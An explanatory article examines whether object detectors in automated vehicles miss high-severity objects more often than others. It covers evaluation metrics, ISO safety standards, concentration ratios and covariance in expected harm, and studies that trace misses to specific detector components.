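# Do object detectors in self-driving cars miss the most dangerous objects most often?

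## What are a missed detection, a confidence score and a high-severity scene?

An object detector is a program that automated vehicles rely on to find cars, pedestrians, cyclists and obstacles in sensor data. It outputs what each object is and where it is. Current detectors are neural networks trained on large collections of camera images or laser scans with a labelled box around each object. Detectors make two kinds of error. A false alarm, or false positive, is a box that matches no real object. A missed detection, also called a miss or false negative, is a real object for which the detector outputs no matching box.

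Object detectors often miss objects. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) tested three detectors on two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. At the setting it used, no detector found more than about 70% of the labelled cars. The danger depends on which objects a detector misses. A vehicle may drive safely for years despite missing parked cars two lanes away, but not if it misses pedestrians stepping off the kerb at the same rate.

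### From camera frame to planner

Automated driving software usually runs in stages, with sensing followed by perception, planning and control. The detector is part of perception. For each camera frame, it proposes a large number of candidate boxes, often thousands, most of which contain no object. It gives each box a score for every class it was trained to recognize, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist. The class with the highest score usually becomes the box's label, and that score, a number between 0 and 1, becomes its confidence. A confidence of 0.8 means the detector is right eight times in ten only if the detector is well calibrated.

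Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, describe the confidence threshold as a configuration parameter: boxes that score above it count as predictions, and the rest are discarded. A pedestrian's box that scores 0.34 is kept at a threshold of 0.3 and discarded at 0.4, even though the pedestrian and the network are the same.

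Several surviving boxes often cover the same object, so many detectors then remove duplicates. The standard procedure, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it heavily. (Two people walking close together can lose a box this way. Some newer designs learn to output one box per object and skip the step.)

The remaining boxes go to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame, estimates how fast each object is moving, and can usually keep track of an object that the detector briefly misses. The planner then chooses a path and speed around the tracked objects. If a pedestrian is not among them, the car will drive as though the pedestrian were not there, unless another sensor detects the pedestrian or a separate emergency-braking system activates.

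A lower threshold would detect some of the missed objects but cause more false alarms. Ceccarelli and Montecchi connect misses mainly with safety and false alarms with reliability, meaning continuous service without needless interruptions. In one nuScenes scene, for example, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom object that persisted for 19 seconds about 20 metres ahead of the car. By their measure, braking for it would have slowed the car by roughly 26 km/h.

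### Matching boxes to real objects

Evaluators count errors by comparing the detector's boxes with the labelled ones, called the ground truth. They need a rule for when two boxes refer to the same object, and two rules are common.

Intersection over union divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. The ratio is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no overlap, and a match typically requires at least 0.5. Suppose a car seen from above is 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and the detector places its box 0.3 metres too far forward. The boxes share 7.4 square metres out of 8.6, so the ratio is 0.86 and the car counts as found. The same error on a pedestrian, with a box 0.6 metres square, gives a ratio of only 0.33, so the pedestrian counts as missed.

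The alternative is to use the distance between centres, which ignores the size of the box. Kaul and colleagues pair boxes with labelled objects one to one in each frame and accept a pair if the centres are within 2 metres of each other. An accepted pair is a true positive, a labelled object without a partner is a miss, and a box without a partner is a false positive. Nobody counts true negatives, because an image contains infinitely many places where a detector correctly draws no box.

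Whether an object counts as missed depends partly on the rule. As Kaul and colleagues point out, an object whose box is 2.1 metres off counts as a miss, and perhaps looks like a critical one, even though a real planner might have handled the error. The rule can also be too lenient: a box that puts a pedestrian 1.9 metres to the side, on the pavement instead of in the lane, counts as a correct detection.

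### What average precision leaves out

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is one minus recall. With $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ for the numbers of true positives, false positives and misses:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Both change with the threshold. Average precision therefore runs through the thresholds from high to low and adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the recall gained there:

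$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over the object classes (some benchmarks also average over several matching limits). It is the usual measure for ranking detectors.

For example, a frame might contain four labelled road users, treated as one class for simplicity: a pedestrian crossing 10 metres ahead, a car driving 30 metres ahead, a cyclist on a separate path, and a car parked 50 metres away. Detector A misses only the parked car, while Detector B misses only the pedestrian. Each also produces one false alarm, and their scores happen to be identical.

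| Score of box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far | Added to average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

Both detectors score 0.69. At 50 km/h the self-driving car reaches the pedestrian's position in 0.7 seconds and the parked car's in 3.6 seconds, but the calculation includes neither time. Calculating recall separately for each class does not help much, because one missed pedestrian lowers pedestrian recall by one divided by the number of labelled pedestrians. A missed pedestrian therefore lowers recall for its class more than a missed car does only if the test set has fewer pedestrians than cars.

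Researchers have proposed metrics that account for collision risk. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) reports recall separately for groups of objects ranked by that risk, starting with objects that pose an imminent risk. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight each object by its distance, course and time to a possible collision. When they re-scored nine detectors on nuScenes this way, the ranking changed under several settings, and the detectors at the top of the ordinary ranking were not always preferable.

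### Severity, criticality, exposure and risk

Severity is how bad the outcome would be if an object stayed undetected. A high-severity scene contains at least one object that, if undetected, could plausibly lead to serious injury or death. Severity is hard to judge from a recording because the recorded car usually did not crash, so researchers tend to measure criticality instead, which is how urgently the car must brake or steer to avoid the object.

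How urgently a car must respond to an object doesn't always match how severe a collision would be. In a traffic jam, the car must respond immediately to a bumper a metre ahead, but hitting it at walking pace will probably injure nobody. A collision with a motorcyclist approaching fast could be fatal, even if the rider is still too far away for the car to need to respond.

Criticality has no agreed definition either. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the need to perceive a particular object to avoid a safety-critical situation. By this definition, a pedestrian crossing in front of the car is critical, but a vehicle behind it driving the other way is not. The paper compares existing measures on pedestrians in simulated accident scenes, and the results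 differ widely. Time to collision (how long until two road users meet at their current speeds) identified only 3% of the pedestrians labelled critical, though 99% of the pedestrians it flagged were correct. A related measure, time to accident, identified 97%, but only 9% of the pedestrians it flagged were correct. Any claim that detectors miss "critical" objects therefore depends heavily on how criticality is measured.

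Exposure is how often the dangerous situation arises. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, a definition reproduced in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*. Missing a pedestrian on an empty motorway at night could be very severe but add little to total risk if people almost never walk there.

### How the safety standards treat a miss

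Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on three scales, which Becker, Nasser and Brewer (2020) describe in *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications*.

| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening (survival uncertain) or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | E0: incredible | E4: high probability |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |

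*Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018) defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D carrying the strictest development requirements. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. The same fault can receive different levels depending on which system causes it. For a bus, Becker and colleagues rate unwanted acceleration C when it comes from adaptive cruise control, which could drive the bus into a pedestrian at over 30 miles per hour, and A when it comes from a low-speed parking system.

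Hazards are harder to control without a driver. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) apply the scheme to neural-network perception in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. One hazard they list is a collision after a failure to detect objects in unseen conditions, and they give its severity as fatal injury. For errors that an attacker provokes, they rate controllability as C3 because a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on.

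These ratings apply to a hazard in a type of situation, such as city driving with heavy pedestrian traffic. They do not rate individual pedestrians in a given frame, so studies of detectors need criticality measures. Analysts also have to keep the situations fairly broad, because adding enough detail (rain, dusk, a bend, a child) makes a situation look so improbable that the required safety level drops.

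A larger gap is that ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, and a detector that misses a pedestrian against low sun may not have malfunctioned, since the camera works and the software runs as its developers wrote it. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that come from an inadequate specification or from the performance limits of a system without faults. ISO (2022) lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly among the causes, and says such factors are particularly relevant to machine learning. Low sun in this example would be a "triggering condition", a feature of the scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour.

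ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) explains the scheme as it appeared in the standard's 2019 forerunner. Developers use analysis, simulation and road tests to look for unsafe scenarios they don't yet know about, then fix the system or restrict its use. The specialists interviewed for the paper thought it unlikely that anyone would ever find all of these scenarios. A severe miss in circumstances nobody thought to test would be among those left undiscovered.

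### Counting by object, frame or track

Published miss rates use different units. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for four seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, so the dataset holds 40 labelled boxes of one person. The detector misses the pedestrian in the first ten frames and finds them in the other thirty. Counting by object, where each labelled box in a frame is one object, gives a miss rate of 25%. Counting by frame gives the number of frames with at least one miss, so a second pedestrian missed in the same ten frames would not change the result. Counting by track treats the person's appearances over consecutive frames as one unit. The pedestrian counts as detected if the rule requires only one detection, but as missed if the rule treats any gap as a miss.

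The timing of the misses also matters, but it doesn't change the counts by object or by frame. If the ten misses fall on every fourth frame, each gap lasts a tenth of a second, which a tracker can probably bridge. Ten consecutive misses at the start leave a full second without a detection, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

Kaul and colleagues match boxes frame by frame, then group the errors by track and record the hardest braking each missed object would have required at any moment. In Argoverse 2, one car in the self-driving vehicle's own lane went undetected for about 16 seconds. The dataset has ten labelled frames a second, so this is about 160 misses when counted by frame but only one when counted by track. In nuScenes, which has two labelled frames a second, the same event would have produced about 32 misses by frame.

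### Two rival pictures

On one view, most misses are borderline and matter little. The object is far away, half hidden or off to the side, and the detector put a box of the right class in the right place but scored it just under the threshold. The score rises above the threshold a frame or two later, long before the car needs to react. If this is right, average recall makes detectors look more dangerous than they are, and a lower threshold or a better tracker would fix much of the problem.

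The opposing view is that misses are concentrated in the most dangerous scenes. When a child runs out from between parked cars, the scene is dangerous because the child is hidden until the last moment, which also makes the child hard to detect. Darkness and unusual objects could have a similar effect. The detector may also produce no usable box for such objects at any reasonable threshold, so lowering the threshold would not recover them.

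Of the missed cars and trucks that Kaul and colleagues tracked on nuScenes, 70% to 84% would have required only comfortable braking. But BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and laser data, had both the fewest false alarms of the detectors tested and the largest share of its misses in the most urgent category. Kaul and colleagues suggest that detectors find the easy objects first and leave the hardest. Their collision check ignores lanes, which inflates the urgent category. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical or worse were not in the vehicle's path. Neither result shows whether detectors miss dangerous objects more often, because neither compares the miss rate among dangerous objects with the rate among all objects.

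## What would it mean for misses to concentrate in severe scenes?

Misses concentrate on severe objects if the detector misses a larger share of them than of objects in general. The concentration ratio measures this by dividing one miss rate by the other:

$$C = \frac{P(\text{miss}\mid\text{severe})}{P(\text{miss})}$$

At a ratio of 1, the detector misses severe objects exactly as often as objects overall. At 3 it misses them three times as often, and below 1 it finds them more reliably than average. Bayes' rule gives a second way to calculate the same number. Since $P(\text{miss}\mid\text{severe}) = P(\text{severe}\mid\text{miss})\,P(\text{miss})/P(\text{severe})$, dividing by $P(\text{miss})$ leaves

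$$C = \frac{P(\text{severe}\mid\text{miss})}{P(\text{severe})}$$

This is the share of misses that are severe, divided by the share of all objects that are severe.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 labelled objects, 100 of them severe, and a detector misses 500.

| | Misses spread evenly | Misses concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe objects missed | 5 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Miss rate among severe objects | 5% | 50% |
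| Miss rate among all objects | 5% | 5% |
| Share of misses that are severe | 1% | 10% |
| Concentration ratio | 1 | 10 |
| Overall recall | 95% | 95% |

In the right-hand column, the detector misses half of the severe objects, but 90% of its misses are harmless. So most misses can be harmless even when misses concentrate on severe objects. Even if the detector missed all 100 severe objects, 400 of its 500 misses would be harmless, because severe objects are rare.

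Studies that rate only the errors, like that of Kaul and colleagues, give $P(\text{severe}\mid\text{miss})$ but lack the base rate, $P(\text{severe})$. For example, *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) scores a scene from KITTI, an older driving dataset, in which the detector found five objects and missed four. Two of the missed objects were safety-critical. If all five detected objects were also critical, the detector missed two of seven critical objects, and the ratio of $P(\text{severe}\mid\text{miss})$ to $P(\text{severe})$ is 0.64. If none of the five was critical, it missed both critical objects, and the ratio is 2.25.

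The ratio $C$ also can't exceed $1/P(\text{miss})$, because a miss rate can't exceed 100%. This limit is 20 for a detector that misses 5% of objects and 3.3 for one that misses 30%. Raising the confidence threshold until the detector misses everything would bring the ratio to exactly 1. A low ratio alone therefore doesn't show that a detector is good, and ratios are only comparable between detectors with similar recall.

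Counting pedestrians instead of frames can reverse the answer. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, scored 1,000 camera frames by the risk conditions they met, such as small pedestrians or pedestrians close to vehicles, and selected the 200 highest-scoring frames. A small detector missed at least one pedestrian under such conditions in 98.5% of the selected frames, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames. But its miss rate per pedestrian was lower in the selected frames (87.3%) than in the random ones (95.5%).

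Both comparisons are flawed. In the full pool, 634 frames met no risk condition and by definition could not count, so a random sample could hardly have scored much above 37%. The per-pedestrian figure probably errs in the other direction, because Hüger tagged several conditions from the detector's own boxes. A frame in which the detector found nobody could therefore qualify only through darkness, blur or glare. The risk score also gives extra weight to conditions that make detection difficult, so it doesn't measure severity alone.

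### From miss rates to expected harm

Severity need not be a yes-or-no matter. Let $M$ be 1 if the detector misses an object and 0 if it finds it, and let $S$ be the object's severity on some numerical scale. If a miss always led to the outcome that $S$ describes, the average of the product, $E[MS]$, would be the expected harm per object. The covariance of $M$ and $S$ is the average product of their deviations from their means:

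$$\mathrm{Cov}(M,S) = E\big[(M-E[M])(S-E[S])\big] = E[MS] - E[M]\,E[S]$$

Rearranging gives

$$E[MS] = E[M]\,E[S] + \mathrm{Cov}(M,S)$$

Anyone who multiplies the average miss rate by the average severity and calls the result the risk has silently set the covariance to zero.

In the example above, let $S$ be 1 for severe objects and 0 for the rest. The product of the averages is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 5 severe misses per 10,000 objects. This is correct when misses are spread evenly, but when they are concentrated the true figure is 50, so the covariance accounts for nine-tenths of the harm. With this yes-or-no severity, the covariance equals $(C-1)\,P(\text{miss})\,P(\text{severe})$. In the concentrated case, the harm is ten times the product of the averages, even though the correlation coefficient between missing an object and its being severe is only about 0.21, which most people would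 call weak.

Terrorism analysts have argued over a formula with the same flaw. US agencies used risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence to set priorities for protecting infrastructure, and Cox (2008) objected that the product ignores correlations among its components. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that these correlations can reverse the formula's rankings. Detector rankings can be reversed in the same way. Suppose one detector misses 5% of objects with a concentration ratio of 10, and another misses 8% with a ratio of 1. The product of averages gives 5 expected severe misses per 10,000 objects for the first and 8 for the second, which makes the first look safer, but the actual numbers are 50 and 8.

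The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) also rejected the plain product for terrorism, but judged the department's flood, earthquake and hurricane models, which use the same formula, to be near the state of the art. One problem with terrorism is that attackers look for weak spots. A common cause can produce a covariance between misses and severity even though pedestrians don't seek out a detector's weak spots. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of rain, which reduces visibility and makes the road slippery.

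Suppose it rains during 10% of driving but in 60% of the scenes where the road is slippery, and the detector misses 20% of objects in rain and 2% otherwise. Its miss rate is 3.8% overall but 12.8% on slippery roads, where the car needs longer to stop. The concentration ratio for those scenes is 3.4, even though slipperiness has no effect on the detector.

Salay and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying conditional probabilities. For each type of hazardous scenario, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, they write the probability of a crash caused by misses as

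$$P(\text{crash}\mid\text{scenario, misses}) \times P(\text{misses}\mid\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{scenario})$$

"Misses" here means a run of errors that could make the car do something dangerous, such as starting a turn in front of an oncoming car. The middle factor is the miss rate within the hazardous scenario, and average recall can't replace it. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes a more direct method, which uses a statistical upper limit on a component's error rate on new data as an input to the risk analysis. If that limit applies to the average error rate over all inputs, the inference from error rate to risk holds only when errors are no more common in hazardous situations than elsewhere.

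### What to count as harm

Training usually leaves $S$ out. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that the usual loss functions (the error scores that training minimizes) don't distinguish errors by their effect on safety. It discusses defining a model's safety by its expected harm instead, $E[L(X; h(X); Y)]$, where $L$ is the harm, $X$ the input, $h(X)$ the model's output and $Y$ the truth. $L$ has to depend directly on the input because the same mistake can be dangerous in one place and trivial in another, as *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) also argues.

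Unavoidable collisions complicate the measurement of severity. If a child appears three metres in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car covers that distance in about 0.2 seconds, before its brakes could act. If $S$ means how bad the outcome is when the object stays undetected, severity is very high here, even though detecting the child would have changed little. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) weights each miss by the difference in risk between detecting and not detecting the other aircraft, so the weight is low when a collision will happen either way. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a similar measure called incurred severity, which is the worst-case severity of the car's actions under the tested perception system minus that under a reference system.

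The difference better measures how much harm a detector causes. It will tend to give a lower concentration ratio than raw severity when the objects that are hardest to detect also appear too late to avoid.

### Three forms of the assumption

The claim that detectors do not fail systematically on high-risk inputs can mean at least three different things, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Assumption | What it requires | What it supports |
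|---|---|---|
| Independence | The miss rate is the same at every level of severity | Expected harm equals average miss rate times average severity |
| No positive covariance | $\mathrm{Cov}(M,S) \le 0$ | Expected harm is at most that product |
| Bounded miss rate | On every high-risk subset, the miss rate stays below a stated limit | Harm from those subsets stays below a limit that engineers can calculate |

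Misses are almost certainly not independent of severity, since distance alone affects both how urgent an object is and how easy it is to detect. But this dependence could make a detector safer than its average miss rate suggests.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi provide some evidence of this. Their criticality score for a car combines three values between 0 and 1, for its present distance, how close it will pass and how soon:

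$$\kappa = 1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

Their safety-weighted recall is roughly the share of total criticality that belongs to objects the detector finds. If it exceeds ordinary recall, the covariance is negative. They report that safety-weighted average precision is generally higher than ordinary average precision, because distant cars are harder to detect and receive less weight. That suggests a negative covariance, at least for cars and on this scale. Yet one of their detectors missed a car with a criticality of 0.98 that was right next to the vehicle.

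An overall covariance of zero or less can also hide a positive one within groups. Suppose the 10,000 objects divide by distance as follows:

| | Near | Far | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed | 20 (1%) | 480 (6%) | 500 (5%) |
| Severe objects | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Severe objects missed | 4 (4.4%) | 1 (10%) | 5 (5%) |
| Concentration ratio | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1 |

Overall, the ratio is 1 and the covariance is zero, so multiplying the averages gives the right total. But at either distance, the detector misses severe objects more often than others. Something other than distance, perhaps occlusion, makes severe objects harder to detect. This effect doesn't show up in the overall ratio because most severe objects are near, and near objects are easier to detect.

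A safety case (the structured argument that a system is safe enough) requires a limit on the miss rate, which has little to do with the ratio of the severe miss rate to the overall one. A detector that misses 0.01% of all objects and 0.1% of severe ones has a ratio of 10, but it is far safer than one that misses 5% of both. Salay and colleagues set such limits separately for each hazardous scenario and for each condition that affects perception within it, such as rain or an unusual surface, then add up the resulting risks.

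Their method depends on the list of scenarios being nearly complete. They suggest a possible starting point, a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. But those crashes involved human drivers, and a detector may well fail in situations that people handle easily.

None of the three assumptions follows from average recall. All that recall guarantees is that severe misses can't outnumber misses in total, so

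$$P(\text{miss}\mid\text{severe}) \le \frac{P(\text{miss})}{P(\text{severe})}$$

If 1% of objects are severe, overall recall must be at least 99.99% to guarantee by itself that a detector misses no more than 1% of the severe ones. The best recall that Kaul and colleagues measured for cars was roughly 70%, and a detector with that recall could miss every severe object.

*ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for systems that warn pedestrians of obstacles, notes that a model can have strong overall recall while missing every fire hydrant, since people and cars alone make up 36.2% of its test objects. *EPSM* (2025) scored detection on DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated crashes. Recall was high in most scenarios and fell to 0.667 in only a few, but the paper's safety score for objects ranged from 0.02 to 1.00. The two measures agreed in most scenarios, so recall still has some value as a guide.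 Testing directly whether misses concentrate in severe scenes requires enough severe objects in every subset, and such objects are rare.

### Borderline and severe are separate questions

Whether a miss is borderline or silent (with no usable box at all) depends on the detector's output. Whether it is severe depends on the road: where the object is, how it is moving and what the car is about to do. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) accordingly recommends hazard analysis of the whole system for finding out where an error would be dangerous. A miss can therefore fall into any of four combinations, shown here for a threshold of 0.3:

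| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline miss | A car parked 50 metres away in another lane; its box scores 0.28 | A pedestrian crossing 15 metres ahead at dusk; the box scores 0.28 |
| Silent miss | A car behind a hedge on a side road; no box | A motorcyclist approaching fast against low sun; no box |

Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would recover both objects in the top row but neither in the bottom row. How much this improves safety depends on how many of the severe misses are borderline, like those in the top row, and we can't infer that from the share of all misses that are borderline. Suppose that 400 of the 500 misses in the earlier example are borderline. A threshold low enough to recover all 400 raises overall recall from 95% to 99%. If 45 of the 50 severe misses are borderline, 5 severe misses remain, but if only 5 are borderline, 45 remain.

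## Are misses borderline cases, or does the detector see nothing at all?

Lowering the confidence threshold recovers only borderline misses. Detectors also miss objects for other reasons, and the reason often can't be determined from their output. In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) therefore looked inside two detectors and traced each missed object to the component that lost it.

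Both detectors start from anchors, which are preset boxes of various sizes and shapes laid out in a dense grid over the image. Faster R-CNN's first network keeps only the anchors most likely to contain an object and passes on about 1,000 of these "proposals" for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. RetinaNet treats every anchor as a proposal, giving 163,206 for the same image. In both detectors, a regressor then shifts and resizes each proposal to fit the object, a classifier scores it for every class and for "background", and non-maximum suppression removes duplicates.

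An object can drop out at five points:

- No proposal covers the object. The classifier never scores a box that fits it, so the output contains no trace of it at any threshold.
- The regressor moves a good proposal off the object. A box remains nearby, perhaps with a high score, but it counts as misplaced.
- The classifier scores the object as background. A well-placed box exists, and its score for the right class could be anything from zero to just under the threshold.
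- The classifier gives the object another class. A well-placed box survives with the wrong label. (The car will probably still brake for a cyclist labelled as a pedestrian, though it may predict the cyclist's path badly.)
- Duplicate removal deletes the good box because a worse one nearby scored higher. The good box had already passed the threshold, so lowering the threshold doesn't bring it back.

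Most borderline misses are objects the detector classified as background. A few may be objects it gave the wrong label, such as a cyclist whose box scores 0.35 for pedestrian and 0.28 for cyclist.

### What Miller and colleagues found

Miller and colleagues counted an object as detected only if a box overlapped it by at least 0.5 (intersection over union) and scored at least 0.3. For each missed object, they first looked for a final box that overlapped it enough. If that box had passed the score threshold for the right class, they attributed the miss to duplicate removal. If it had passed only for another class, they recorded the miss as a wrong label, and if it had passed for no class, they recorded it as background. If no final box overlapped the object enough, they checked whether a proposal had overlapped it enough before the regressor moved it.

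On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of 36,335 objects and RetinaNet missed 32.7%. The misses divided as follows:

| Cause of the miss | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No proposal covered the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| Regressor moved the box off it | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Classifier scored it as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| Classifier gave it another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
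| Duplicate removal deleted the good box | 7.1% | 6.6% |

Miller and colleagues blame the classifier for the last three rows, which add up to 77.5% for Faster R-CNN and 94% for RetinaNet. They count duplicate removal as a classifier failure because it uses the classifier's scores to decide which box to keep.

So the detectors had a well-placed box for most of the objects they missed. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the misses were borderline cases, especially for RetinaNet. With 163,206 anchors in an image, some box will cover almost any object, even if the network didn't respond to it.

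The mix of causes changed on images collected by robots. In one dataset, a person rotated books, bottles and cups in front of a humanoid robot, and the share of misses caused by wrong labels rose by 44 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and 55 for RetinaNet, to more than half. In another, from robots exploring underground, scoring objects as background accounted for 82.8% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94.6% of RetinaNet's. Low-light photographs from the internet gave roughly the same mix as COCO, and replacing the network that extracts image features made little difference. None of these datasets contains driving footage, so the percentages may not apply to driving.

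In a companion study, *Why Object Detectors Fail*, Miller, Goode and colleagues ran the same two detectors on five image collections. Objects that no proposal covered tended to be small, while mislabeled objects tended to be large. If this holds on the road, a distant pedestrian is more likely than a nearby one to have no proposal at all.

A detector's final output alone can mislead about why it missed an object. Miller and colleagues compared their results with those of TIDE, a widely used tool that classifies errors using only the final boxes. TIDE attributed about 40% of the misses to poor localization, with or without a wrong class. But the regressor, the component that places the boxes, caused at most 2.5%. Often the detector had produced a well-placed box but discarded it in favor of a badly placed one with a higher score.

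### Newer detectors

Faster R-CNN dates from 2015 and RetinaNet from 2017. Many newer detectors are anchor-free (they predict boxes directly instead of adjusting preset ones) or use transformers, which output a fixed number of boxes. Miller and colleagues left both kinds to future work.

The closest equivalent for an anchor-free detector comes from Sadoun, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *SparseVoxelDet*. Their detector finds drones with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel. At a threshold of 0.25 it missed 15,215 drones, or 12.5% of the total:

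| What the detector had for the missed drone | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| A box that scored below the threshold | 67.6% |
| A box above the threshold, but badly placed | 21.7% |
| A good box that duplicate removal deleted | 8.7% |
| No overlapping box | 2.0% |

On these figures, the detector almost never missed a drone completely. But Sadoun and colleagues kept only boxes that scored at least 0.05, so the largest group runs from 0.05 to 0.25, and they don't report how many scored near 0.25. Detecting drones against the sky is also very different from detecting pedestrians between parked cars.

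Low scores mean something different in transformer detectors. Training pairs each real object with exactly one of several hundred boxes and penalizes the detector for scoring the others as objects. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, show that the best strategy under this rule is to give one box a meaningful score and push the rest towards zero, even when they fit the object well. A well-placed box with a score of 0.01 is therefore normal even for an object that the detector finds easily. For a missed object, the relevant score is that of its best box. Park and colleagues found that this score drops when the model is uncertain, while the scores of the other boxes stay the same or rise slightly.

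Some misses by transformers seem to be recoverable. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) modified RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector, in a way that generally raised its scores. Misses fell at every fixed threshold tested, but false alarms rose by 124% at a threshold of 0.3.

No one seems to have broken down misses by component yet for 3D detectors on driving data. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, sorts the detectors' wrong boxes by type but labels every unmatched object simply as a miss. *TRIM* (2026), which tries to predict misses while the car is driving, flags a frame if any road user in the corridor ahead has no box scoring above 0.1 within 3 metres. Its labels don't distinguish a road user with no box from one whose box is 4 metres off.

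There is some evidence that duplicate removal and misplaced boxes matter more in 3D, at least for pedestrians. *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling* (2026) tested a detector on laser scans from roadside sensors. The original setting deleted any box that overlapped a higher-scoring one by more than 0.3. Two boxes 0.7 metres square reach that overlap when they are side by side with centres about 38 centimetres apart, so the rule deleted correct boxes for people standing in groups. Raising the limit to 0.7 for pedestrians increased mean average precision from 0.075 to 0.43. Many of the pedestrians still missed had a box on them, but its centre was too far off, relative to a person's small footprint, to count as a match.

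### Measuring how close a miss was

The largest category of misses in Miller and colleagues' results, objects scored as background, includes both borderline misses, such as a pedestrian whose best box scored 0.29, and silent ones, such as a pedestrian whose best box scored 0.001. We therefore can't tell from their figures of 58% and 78% which kind is more common.

A fairly simple measurement would. For each missed object $g$ of class $c$, take all the boxes that cover it, before thresholding and duplicate removal, and record the highest score for the right class:

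$$s^*(g) = \max_{b\,:\,\mathrm{IoU}(b,g)\,\ge\,0.5} s_c(b)$$

If no box covers the object, $s^*$ is zero. A histogram of $s^*$ over all missed objects would show borderline misses just under the threshold and silent misses near zero. Any values above the threshold would come from good boxes that duplicate removal deleted. Separate histograms for severe objects and the rest would show whether severe misses are more often silent. It would also help to plot the scores of boxes on empty road, because a score of 0.05 on a missed object is useless if thousands of empty patches score the same.

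No published study seems to report this histogram split by severity. The nearest thing on driving data is a set of miss rates at several thresholds from Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities, with thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Subtracting each miss rate from the next gives a coarse version of the histogram. For a threshold of 0.5, four of the detectors come out as follows:

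| Detector | Pedestrians missed | No matching box at any score | Best box below 0.25 | Best box 0.25 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 8.1% | 15% of misses | 54% | 31% |
| F2DNet | 20.1% | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| YOLOv12-X | 27.5% | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| MGAN | 44.4% | 34% | 60% | 6% |

Across the eight detectors, 10% to 35% of misses had no matching box, and 6% to 43% had one that scored 0.25 or more. The rest had a box that scored below 0.25, and this was the largest group for six of the eight detectors. Most missed pedestrians therefore had a box of some kind, which doesn't fit well with the view that the detector sees nothing. The results also don't fit the view that most misses are borderline, unless many of the scores below 0.25 are close to it. The group with no matching box includes cases where duplicate removal had deleted a good box.

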